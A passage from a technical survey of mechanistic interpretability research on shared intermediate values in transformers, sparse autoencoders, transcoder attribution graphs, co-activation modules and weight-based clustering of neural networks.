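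A short path through the middle of the model selects the rules. The layer-4 MLP (Chawla and colleagues number the layers from 1) compares the possible boards. Its output separates the games on squares where the boards disagree, with an average reading of 2.16, but hardly at all on other squares, where the average is about 0. Head 5 in layer 5 passes this information on, and the layer-5 MLP uses it.

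The researchers identified the path by setting each component's output at the last token to zero and measuring how much a probe's margin in favour of the correct game fell. The margin fell by 3.97 for the layer-4 MLP, 1.77 for head 5 and 1.16 for the layer-5 MLP, compared with 0.17 for the next most important head in layer 5. Part of the drop for the layer-4 MLP is indirect, because removing its output leaves head 5 with less to pass on.

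The researchers then steered the path on new openings that were still legal in both games. Without steering, Classic moves received 48% of the probability that the model gave to moves legal in only one game. This share rose to 68% when the researchers pushed towards Classic and fell to 1% when they pushed towards NoMidFlip. Steering the runner-up head had no effect.

Ablating the path lowered the total probability of legal moves only slightly, from 0.999 to 0.964, but raised the probability of moves that were legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. A test that averaged over all positions could easily miss this path, because it matters only where the games conflict.

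The model trained on Classic and DelFlank handled conflict differently. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect only about 19,500 to still be legal in Classic at move 5, and about 19 at move 10. On longer games that were legal in both, probes at layer 5 read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Apparently, the model's computation favored Classic early on, and its representation of the DelFlank board then degraded. Steering at layer 5 no longer worked, but steering at layer 2 shifted the predictions towards DelFlank moves and raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%.

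These models therefore use one format for both games when the games overlap, but do not always keep both games' values. The researchers trained each model only once, on an equal mixture of two games. The games also use the same board, which makes sharing unusually useful.

### One entity reached from different facts

In two-step questions, many different facts can supply the same bridge entity. If Anna's teacher and David's boss are both Ben, a model that represents Ben the same way in both cases could save work by using a single circuit to find his neighbour. On the staged account of such questions, the later layers perform this second lookup.

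Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested whether a transformer learns such a shared format. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 invented facts, linking 2,000 entities through 200 relations, and on 273,600 two-step questions that used only 95% of those facts. I will call the facts used in the questions "practised" and the other 5%, which the model saw only as single facts, "isolated".

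At first the model memorised the training questions. Much later it began to answer new questions made from practised facts, and eventually answered all of them correctly. Later still, it improved on questions whose first fact was isolated, but its accuracy stayed near chance when the second fact was isolated, although it had learned every fact.

The researchers tracked the format of the bridge entity over training. In a training question such as "Who is the neighbour of Anna's teacher?", the bridge entity is the teacher, Ben, and his vector forms by layer 5 at the token for the first relation. They replaced this vector with the vector for Ben from another fact, such as "David's boss", and checked whether the model still named Ben's neighbour. They also replaced the vector at the second relation with one from a question with a different answer, so that it could not already contain the right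 answer.

Early in training the swap usually failed, so the model was representing Ben differently in each context. Swaps from practised facts began to succeed at about the time the model began to answer new questions made from practised facts. Swaps from isolated facts began to succeed later, as the model improved on questions that start with an isolated fact. Replacing the vector with random noise reduced accuracy, so the model was using that position. The matching times suggest that the shared format makes the new answers possible, though some other change during training could have produced both the format and the answers.

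### When the second lookup cannot read the value

The model failed when the fact about Ben's neighbour was isolated, even though it represented Ben in a shared format. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to where the model stores facts.

Given the single fact "Ben's neighbour", the lower layers read the token for Ben and find Carla. By layer 5, the vector at the relation token already represents Carla, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. In the two-step question, the lower layers find Ben, so the upper layers have to combine their vector for Ben with "neighbour" to find Carla. They learned to do this for practised facts, but training never required it for isolated facts. As in Biran and colleagues' explanation, the lower layers that store the fact have already run. Those layers also need Ben as an input token rather than a layer-5 vector.

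One test of this explanation fitted a linear map from the vector after layer 5 to the vector after the last layer. The map was nearly perfect for single facts and much worse for two-step questions, as expected if the upper layers do a lookup only for the two-step questions.

The researchers got stronger evidence by changing the model. When they trained only the upper layers on isolated facts, presented as pairs of internal vectors and never as two-step questions, accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially. They also trained a looped model, in which the top four layers have the same weights as the bottom four. The second pass through these weights can use the facts stored for the first if the vector for Ben is in a format the layers can read.

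| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model | Looped model, natural-language facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Partial success | 97% | 98% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

Looping made the formats more similar. The cosine similarity between the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 and the same entity's vector as an input at layer 1 was −0.003 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one. Looping could help in other ways, but the extra training of the upper layers also suggests that the mismatch in formats was the cause. So even when every component that computes a value writes it in the same format, the components that store the required fact may be unable to read it.

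### Shared components in language models

Most early evidence of reuse in language models concerned components. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the circuits GPT-2 medium uses for two tasks. One task was indirect object identification, which requires choosing between two names. The other described three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. Of the 32 most important attention heads, 25 (78%) were in both circuits.

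The main difference was in the inhibition heads, which steer the copying heads away from the repeated name in the name task. In the colour task, the inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours, and the model was right only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues intervened on three inhibition heads and a fourth head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Forcing all four to attend to the two wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7%.

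The researchers needed the right answer to know which colours were wrong, so the gain does not show that the model could have done this unaided. The effect on the copying heads is more informative. They attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit, and changing the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%. The copying heads can apparently read the same kind of signal in both tasks, which is evidence that the tasks share an intermediate value as well as components.

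The 78% overlap is weaker evidence by itself, because some components may be necessary for almost everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this on five models with six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. At the level of whole attention heads and MLPs, about 89% of a typical example's circuit consisted of components that appeared in the circuits for at least half of that task's examples. But removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a different method of finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points.

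Circuits made of single MLP neurons showed the opposite pattern. Removing a task's own neurons reduced performance by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's, but only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit appeared in the circuits of at least half of the examples. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six component-level circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them entire MLPs. Two tasks that depend on the same MLP may use different neurons in it, so this overlap does not imply a common algorithm. This criticism applies less directly to Merullo and colleagues, who counted only attention heads and also tested a signal between them.

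In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) show that two tasks' use of the same head may be only weak evidence that they use the same intermediate value. They gave five models identical statements about which points in a graph are connected and changed only the task. The same heads responded to different statements in different tasks, and their outputs affected later components differently.

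### Combining circuits and cutting them into modules

If models build complex operations from shared parts, combining two circuits might produce a third operation. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tested this on a 58-million-parameter transformer trained on ten string-editing operations and their combinations. For each operation, they learned a mask that kept as few neuron activations as possible and replaced the others with their averages.

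Most pairs of circuits shared 20–30% of their combined activations. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and shifting it shared more, 36–42%, but they performed one another's tasks less well than many other circuits did. The copying circuit was the smallest, and the other circuits largely contained it. Several of them could copy a string, but the copying circuit could not do their tasks.

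The clearest sign of composition came from "echo", which repeats the last symbol of a string, so that A B C becomes A B C C. Neither the circuit for repeating a whole string nor the one for reversing it could do this, but the union of the two succeeded 78% of the time. Copying the string and then adding the first symbol of its reverse would produce an echo, though applying the two operations in sequence would not. Mondorf and colleagues did not trace what passes between the two circuits.

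Combining circuits also damaged abilities they already had. The reversing circuit reversed 96% of strings correctly, but its union with the swapping circuit reversed only 45%. Two modules with a clean interface should not interfere with each other this way, although replacing the missing activations with averages may have caused part of the drop.

In *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2025) try to build a vocabulary of reusable modular circuits, following Nanda's proposal. Their method, ModCirc, finds circuits for several tasks, keeps the parts that at least two of them share, and divides these parts into connected modules. A language model then describes each module based on the text that activates it.

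In a medical version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, ModCirc's modules appeared in 32–37% of task circuits, compared with at most 21% for simpler methods. However, the modules' functions were hardly more consistent across tasks, with consistency scores of 0.26–0.40, compared with 0.24–0.39 for the simpler methods. These results show that ModCirc finds components that recur, but they don't establish that the components do the same job each time.

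It also recovered 23 of the 25 known components of the name circuit in GPT-2 small, using only other tasks. But one module contained both an inhibition head and two of the heads that copy names. The signal between these heads is the best candidate for an interface in this circuit, and it lies inside the module rather than between modules. The module's description, "extracting and assessing contextual relevance", is also vague enough to fit many attention heads.

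### Channels between attention heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied the inhibition signal itself in *Talking Heads* (2024). They looked in the weights of GPT-2 small for directions that one head writes and a later head reads. If W_1 describes what the first head writes and W_2 what the later head reads, their composition score is

‖W_1 W_2‖ / (‖W_1‖ ‖W_2‖)

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For whole heads the score was too noisy to use. The researchers therefore split each head's matrix into a sum of simpler matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. For two such matrices, the score is just the absolute cosine similarity between the direction that one writes and the direction that the other reads.

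Typically, one component of an inhibition head matched a copying head much better than the others did. In head 6 of layer 8, for example, the best component's match was five standard deviations above the average. Scaling the output along one such direction switched the copying head from one name to the other. The direction carries the same first-or-second signal that Makelov and colleagues studied in this model.

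The model also uses this channel in a different task, in which it reads a list of objects, then the same list shuffled with one object missing, and has to name the missing object. One direction could not select among more than two objects, but three directions from the inhibition heads could. Different regions of this three-dimensional space made the copying head attend to different positions in the list. With about nine or ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented, which may help explain why the model does badly on long lists.

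When the researchers set the channel to the region for the correct object, accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. As in the colour task, they had to know the answer to do this. The result still supports a shared intermediate value, because the copying heads read positions from the same few directions in both tasks.

### Changing one value for many uses

Studies of larger models have tested shared values more directly. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, asked whether a coding model represents what a program computes separately from its programming language. They propose that the model's internal state is roughly a sum

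Z ≈ Z_0 + Z_F + Z_L + Z_S

with one term common to all tasks and one each for the function, the language and the strategy (recursion or iteration). If so, the difference between "add the digits" and "multiply the digits" should be the same vector in every language.

The researchers estimated this difference from prompts in other languages and added it to the state for a new language. They also blocked the model from rereading the instructions, so it had to rely on the edited state. In three leading open models, these edits usually worked nearly as well as ones estimated in the same language, and the resulting programs passed six tests. Separate edits for function and language also worked together, even when the prompt specified neither. Changing all three factors at once was much harder. The main experiments used only four programming tasks, and the prompts shared exact wording, which probably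 helped.

Similar values can also have different coordinates in different settings. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) finds a 13-dimensional representation of numbers that behaves alike for addition and subtraction, in both text and images. But copying it directly from one setting to another recovered only 45.5% of its effect on average. As with Classic and Iago, one component may not be able to read both versions even though their structure is similar.

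In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), researchers gave a vision-language model an image associated with Ireland, replaced the model's internal representation of Ireland with that of Tunisia, and asked for several facts about the country. When they edited enough directions, most of the answers changed to fit Tunisia. We would expect this if the computations behind those answers used the same intermediate value, but the result comes from one pair of countries, and editing fewer directions gave less control.

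The parts of a model may not use a value even when all of them receive it. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) describes a model with four modules that all receive the same broadcast. The model answered every test question correctly, and setting the broadcast to zero changed none of its 2,048 outputs. A single module could read the whole memory and combine facts by itself. To make the broadcast necessary, the researchers had to split the memory between two readers, so that no module could answer alone.

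## Can interfaces be found without naming the variable first?

A linear probe for Othello-GPT's board failed until Nanda replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". Both sets of labels were guesses, and for most of what a language model computes, nobody knows which labels to try. Several methods therefore start from the activations and look for directions or groups of units that describe them compactly. The researcher then works out what each one represents.

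### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector of activations x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In its simplest form it computes

w = ReLU(W_e x + b)

x̂ = w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + … + w_n d_n

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n)

Each d_i is a direction of length 1, and there are usually many more directions than x has dimensions. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

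The earlier example of three features in a plane shows how this can undo superposition. Suppose the dictionary holds the three directions at 120 degrees to each other, and the encoder W_e takes the dot product of x with each. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving the correct answer, (1, 0, 0). If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the reconstruction has only half the correct length. The method therefore works best when features are rarely active together.

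Every direction in the dictionary is a candidate interface. A researcher can find which earlier parts of the model write to it by comparing their outputs with its row of W_e, and which later parts read it by comparing their input weights with d_i. Changing w_i then tests the feature's effect. The researcher names the feature last, based on the inputs that activate it most. This still involves some guesswork, because the researcher chooses λ and the dictionary size, and the name may not fit.

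### Tracing circuits in Othello without patching

In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) tried this on their own Othello model, which had six layers and 1.2 million parameters. They trained a dictionary on the output of each attention layer and each MLP. Because the residual stream is the sum of these outputs, the input to any later component can be split into contributions from earlier features.

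The dictionaries contained features for the latest move, the owner of a square, empty squares and legal moves. The ownership features distinguished "mine" from "theirs", although nobody had supplied those labels during training. He and colleagues knew from the earlier probing work what to look for, so the test was not entirely blind.

To explain why a feature is active, researchers can trace it back through the model one component at a time. An attention layer's output is a linear function of earlier features once its attention pattern is fixed. Each attention score is a sum of contributions from pairs of features, one at the token that is attending and one at the token it attends to.

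MLPs are harder because they are nonlinear. He et al. keep each neuron on or off as it was in the actual run, and credit each earlier feature with its share of the neuron's input. If two features contribute 3 and 2, the neuron outputs 5 and they get credit for 3 and 2. If they contribute 3 and −5, the neuron is off and both get zero credit, even though the second feature turned it off. The method therefore finds features that activate a neuron more reliably than features that suppress it.

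Starting from one active feature in a randomly chosen game, He and colleagues found a circuit that assembles part of the board. The feature, in the layer-2 attention output at move 8, represented the owners of six squares. Its three main contributors came from three different moves:

- Move 6, by the same player, supplied a square that was still "mine".
- Move 7, by the opponent, supplied three squares stored there as "mine", which are "theirs" from the point of view of move 8.
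- Move 8 supplied a disc that the move itself had just flipped.

One attention head carried the information from the player's own moves and another from the opponent's. This supports the later proposal that Othello models copy colours from partly finished boards at earlier moves. The three contributors accounted for only a small part of the feature's activity, but most of the other contributors had similar meanings.

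In another circuit, a layer-1 MLP feature indicated that a disc had flipped. Its main inputs were three attention features that retrieved three consecutive moves along one line, and the MLP combined them like a logical AND. He et al. also traced a head that attends to the opponent's moves, and found that its scores depended on position information and on features that indicate who made each move. None of these circuits extends to the output, so they are examples of the modular circuits Nanda had proposed.

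To check the MLP step, the researchers took 180 active features and listed the five most important inputs to each. They then made a second list by removing inputs one at a time and recomputing only that MLP. On average, 68% of the inputs that appeared on either list appeared on both. This tests the attribution within a single component, but not whether changing a feature has the predicted effect on the model's moves.

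In 2025 another researcher traced circuits in an even smaller model using only its weights. The model had three layers and 600,000 parameters, and its top prediction on a 6 × 6 board was legal 99.3% of the time. The researcher measured how relevant one feature was to a later one by taking the dot product of the direction the earlier feature writes and the direction the later feature reads.

The researcher traced back from the output for A1 and found a feature that was active whenever A1 was legal. One of its main inputs detected that A1 was empty, A2 was "theirs" and A3 was "mine". Another detected the same pattern along A1, B1 and C1, and others gave evidence that A1 was already occupied. If this is right, the model combines several patterns into a single value for "A1 is legal". The graph also contained a last-layer feature that was active when A1 was legal but lowered its score, much like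 the last-layer neurons in the full-sized model. The researcher had not yet confirmed any of this by patching.

### From transcoders to attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place, but doesn't show how an MLP turns one set of features into another. A transcoder replaces the MLP, taking the same input, computing a sparse set of features, and using them to predict the MLP's output. *DifFRACT* (2026) explains that the connection between two transcoder features along a path through MLPs alone is a fixed number, the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector.

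Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The features at layer k and the predicted MLP output at layer k are

a_k = JumpReLU(E_k x_k)

ŷ_k = D_1→k a_1 + D_2→k a_2 + … + D_k→k a_k

where x_k is the residual stream, E_k is the encoder, and D_j→k maps the features of layer j to the output of layer k. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the prediction error summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features.

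To explain one output on one prompt, the researchers build an attribution graph as follows.

1. They replace every MLP with transcoder features. An error term at each layer and token makes up the difference between the predicted and actual MLP outputs.
2. They freeze the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their values in the original run. The model's output on this prompt stays exactly the same, and the input to each feature is now a linear function of the earlier features.
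3. They compute the direct effect of each feature s on each later feature t. This is A_s→t = a_s × w_s→t, where a_s is the activity of s and w_s→t is the strength of all the linear routes between them. If s has activity 2 and the total strength is 1.5, the effect is 3. The effects on t add up to its input before the threshold.
4. They remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
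5. They inspect the remaining features and group those with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand.
6. They change groups of features in the original model and check that the effects match the graph.

Cross-layer features make the graphs simpler. On an analogy prompt about capitals, paths from input to output averaged 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1.

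This simplification can hide details that matter for finding interfaces. In the same example, Copenhagen and Denmark features seemed to reinforce each other over several layers, but the shorter graph omits this. A cross-layer feature also shows the layer where a value first appears, but not the layer where it is complete.

Anthropic has since released a library for applying the approach to models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts attribution graphs to models that take images as well as text.

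### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Texas is the bridge entity.

The graph contained groups of features for Dallas, Texas, "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The Dallas features activated the Texas features, and the "capital" features activated those for "say a capital". Both routes led to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

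They then tested these connections in the original model by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activity. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left Texas largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to give completions that were not capitals.

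For the swap, Lindsey and colleagues first built a graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, which gave them a group of California features. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they substituted places that are not US states, they needed stronger activations to change the answer. They suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into a circuit that normally handles states.

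The method guarantees some of the agreement between graph and experiment. The researchers hold activations fixed at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer must match the graph's direct effects. The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is better evidence because it is a change in the model's actual output.

The Texas features do well on two of the three tests for an interface, readout and intervention, because their activity distinguishes the state and swapping them changes the capital the model gives, as predicted. The swap doesn't test for a bypass. A bypass test would keep the Texas features fixed, replace what the model represents about Dallas with what it represents about Oakland, and check that the answer was still "Austin". The model might fail this test because of the shortcut.

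### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are from that quarter.

Some of the computation is missing because the transcoder is imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues ran an 18-layer model with transcoder features in place of its MLPs, and no error terms, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts on which the original model was at least 80% confident. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

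Error terms close the gap on a given prompt, but they have no inputs in the graph and no interpretation. In one representative graph, about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced to the input tokens through features, and the rest came from error terms. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit for explaining the inputs to important nodes, was 0.80. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

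Because attention is frozen, the graph also omits why an attention head attended to a particular token, though it includes what the head copies from that token to another. When Haiku was asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answered "B". In the graph, this answer came from a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", and nothing showed how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

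The omission is a serious problem for finding interfaces, because some intermediate values act by directing attention. One example is the pointer that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama, which determines whether later layers fetch the first or second drink in a story. An attribution graph would probably show the word "coffee" moving from the drink's token to the answer but leave out the pointer.

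Each graph also describes a single prompt. The weights between transcoder features are the same for every prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of them hard to interpret. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two features may have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Scaling up the weights between features that are often active together helped, but it also made some very small weights look important.

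A narrower task, the addition of two numbers below 100, gave better results. Among features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible problems, most connections made sense. For example, features for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" fed features for "the sum ends in 5". On the problem 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed only the last digit of Haiku's answer, from 95 to 98. So the model seems to process the final digit separately from the approximate size of the sum. The exact numbers are less reliable, since suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, but the same reasoning would give 92.

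Dictionaries can also split what an analyst would treat as one value into several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries had even narrower features. Grouping the features by hand fixes this for one prompt, but a different subset may be active on the next, and none of the automatic grouping methods they tried was good enough.

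Finally, the replacement may produce the right activations by a different mechanism. The researchers made the same changes to features in the original model and in the version with frozen attention, then compared the effects. These had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but diverged considerably more over further layers.

The interpretability company Goodfire tested the method on a mechanism that was already partly understood. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. An earlier study had found MLP neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, with a boundary that shifts with the starting year. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features that matched GPT-2 small's next token 59% of the time.

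The graph contained features for large numbers and later dates, but they were less tidy than the neurons. The top-ranked input to the answer "18" strongly promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. Another feature affected the output only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11. A further feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use in the task. Goodfire selected features using only the 1711 prompt, and suggests that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The result is still a warning that a sparse dictionary can turn one general rule into a list of special cases, which would make a model look more like a bag of heuristics than it is.

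### Groups of units that are active together

Grouping features by hand is slow, and other researchers have tried to find the groups automatically. Deng, Hu and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B (*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, 2025). For each prompt, they kept the five most active features at each token in each layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt correlated above 0.9. They discarded features active on more than 1% of ordinary text and treated each connected set of the remaining features as a module.

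For a prompt about the capital of China, this produced separate modules for China and for capitals. Deng and colleagues then replaced modules by switching one off and amplifying another. Replacing the China module with the Nigeria module changed the answer from "Beijing" to "Abuja". Replacing the capitals module with the languages module gave "Chinese", and replacing both gave "English".

They repeated this for three sets of tasks: facts about 10 countries, translations of 11 words, and changes to 8 verbs, such as forming the past tense. A replacement succeeded if the model gave the answer that the new modules implied.

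| What the researchers replaced | Country facts | Translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept (a country or word) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation (such as "capital" or "French") | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

Changing a single feature instead of a whole module succeeded less often on country facts, at 83%, 83% and 75%. The country modules were fairly specific, since removing them left accuracy at 100% on the verb tasks and 93% on translation. But removing the verb modules reduced accuracy on country facts to 73%, so those modules evidently included something more general.

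The intervention results for countries and languages are strong, but the researchers chose tasks with known concepts and relations, then selected or combined modules by hand to match them, so they did not discover the variables unaided. Automatic descriptions of the features helped little with this matching. For example, none of the modules from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

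The correlation threshold is also less strict than it looks. In a short prompt, any two features that are active only at the word "China" have a correlation of 1, even if one represents the country and the other an unrelated property of the token. The evidence for what the modules represent therefore comes from the interventions.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, start with less information. They divide all the MLP neurons in a model into K groups, and simultaneously divide a collection of texts into K matching groups, without using topic labels. The aim is for each group of neurons to be especially active on its own texts. If U_k is a group of neurons and S_k its texts, the method maximises the product of two quantities:

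- the average activity over all neuron–text pairs that fall in matching groups
- K / (1/(|U_1||S_1|) + … + 1/(|U_K||S_K|)), which is large when the groups are of similar size

The second quantity prevents trivial answers. It equals 100 for two groups of 100 pairs each, but only about 2 for groups of 199 pairs and 1 pair. The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering. It moves each neuron to the group that most improves the score, then does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

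In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the resulting groups corresponded to topics such as programming, mathematics and writing. With more groups, writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. A simple classifier that received only the average activity of 15 groups identified a text's category about 82% of the time, compared with 79% for groups from a standard clustering method in the largest model.

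This evidence is correlational. A group that is active on programming texts might compute something needed for programming, or might just respond to brackets. The method also assigns each neuron to exactly one group, which rules out overlap, so the groups' separateness is partly a result of the method.

It is still unclear whether a group of co-active units is an interface. Yu and colleagues' groups pass a weak form of the readout test, since their average activity reveals the topic, but a topic is too broad to determine what the model will write next. Deng and colleagues' modules also pass the intervention test on country facts and, less reliably, on translation. Neither study ran the bypass test, which requires holding a module fixed while changing everything else. After Deng and colleagues replaced the language module with the one for currency, "Chinese" was still among the model's top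 answers to a question about China, which suggests that some modules would fail this test.

Clustering by co-activation may also put the boundary in the wrong place. The components that write a value and those that read it are often active on the same inputs, so a clustering method tends to group them together, with the interface inside the group. The China module spans nearly all of Gemma's layers. It might contain many steps of processing, or a single value that persists in the residual stream and is detected again by each layer's autoencoder.

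### Back to single neurons

Nanda had considered using neurons as units, but expected superposition to leave too few with one clear meaning. Results from Ameisen and colleagues seemed to justify that doubt. Their transcoder features did substantially better than the model's own neurons, with weak neuron activity set to zero, on every measure of interpretability and reconstruction they used.

A 2026 paper is more favourable to neurons. According to ScienceToStartup, a website that summarises research, the paper found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and traced circuits through the neurons without training a replacement for them.

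If this result holds widely, neurons have a large practical advantage. They are part of the model, so a graph built from them needs no error terms for the MLPs and no replacement that might work differently from the original. Goodfire's greater-than experiment also supports using neurons, since they gave the tidier account there.

However, sparsity doesn't guarantee that each neuron has one meaning. Even if a few active neurons can explain a single prompt, they might represent different concepts on other inputs. A weight between two of them would then stand for several possible connections, as Olah and colleagues warned about image models.

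An interpretable neuron is also not necessarily an interface. Othello-GPT represents the board along directions in the residual stream, and each neuron is only one of many components that write to or read from them. Interpretable neurons would make it much easier to work out what those components do, but a researcher would still have to find the directions that carry information between them.

Neurons don't explain attention patterns either. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicted in an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that no single tool will be enough. Balsam considers MLPs already fairly sparse and tractable. He expects researchers to describe the residual stream with small groups of directions and to study attention by decomposing the model's weights.

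## Can modules be found in the weights or built in by training?

Sparse autoencoders and co-activation clusters both depend on the texts that a researcher runs through the model. The weights are the same for every input, so a division based on the weights alone would not depend on which texts were chosen. Some researchers have looked for such a division by treating the network as a graph, and others by splitting its weight matrices into simpler parts. Researchers can also change the training so that the network has more separate pieces.

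### Cutting a network where its weights are small

Daniel Filan and colleagues took the graph approach in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). Each neuron is a node, and each weight is an edge whose strength is the weight's absolute value. A good division into groups has strong edges inside the groups and weak edges between them. The normalised cut measures this:

n-cut = cut(X_1)/vol(X_1) + … + cut(X_k)/vol(X_k)

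Here cut(X) is the total strength of the edges that leave group X. To get vol(X), we total the edge strengths for each neuron in the group and add these totals, so edges inside the group count twice. A low score means the groups are well separated.

An example graph has neurons A and B in one layer and C and D in the next. The weights are 4 from A to C, 4 from B to D, 1 from A to D and −1 from B to C. The absolute weights of each neuron's edges add up to 5, so every pair of neurons has a volume of 10.

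| Split | Edge strength between groups | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| A and C / B and D | 2 | 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4 |
| A / B, C and D | 5 | 5/5 + 5/15 = 1.33 |
| A and D / B and C | 8 | 8/10 + 8/10 = 1.6 |
| A and B / C and D | 10 | 10/10 + 10/10 = 2 |

The best split puts A with C and B with D. A large network has too many possible splits to try them all, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, an algorithm that approximates the best one.

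Any network with some large and some small weights will have a fairly low score for some split, so the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the network again for comparison. In the small graph, four of the six possible arrangements of the weights raise the best score from 0.4 to about 1.1.

The networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and were trained to classify handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or small grey versions of photographs (CIFAR-10). Each network was pruned until 90% of its weights were zero, and its neurons were divided into four groups. It was then compared with 320 shuffled versions of itself.

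| Dataset | Dropout | Mean n-cut, trained | Mean n-cut, shuffled | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| MNIST | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| MNIST | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

Without dropout, five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were less modular than all of their shuffled versions. These networks also classified poorly, with a test accuracy of about 42%. The effect of dropout was surprising because one would expect it to make neurons rely on many others instead of a few.

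Even the better scores are far from a clean separation. With four groups, an n-cut of 1.88 means that, on average, 47% of a group's volume comes from edges that leave the group. A low score also doesn't show that the groups do anything meaningful. The researchers trained ten networks without dropout to memorise random labels for 3,000 random images. All ten scored better than their shuffled versions, with the same mean score as the Fashion-MNIST networks, although this task has no subtasks to separate.

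### Side by side or one after the other

A follow-up paper, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), found that six large image classifiers trained by other researchers were each more modular than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled versions. It also tested one possible explanation, that different parts of a network independently compute different things.

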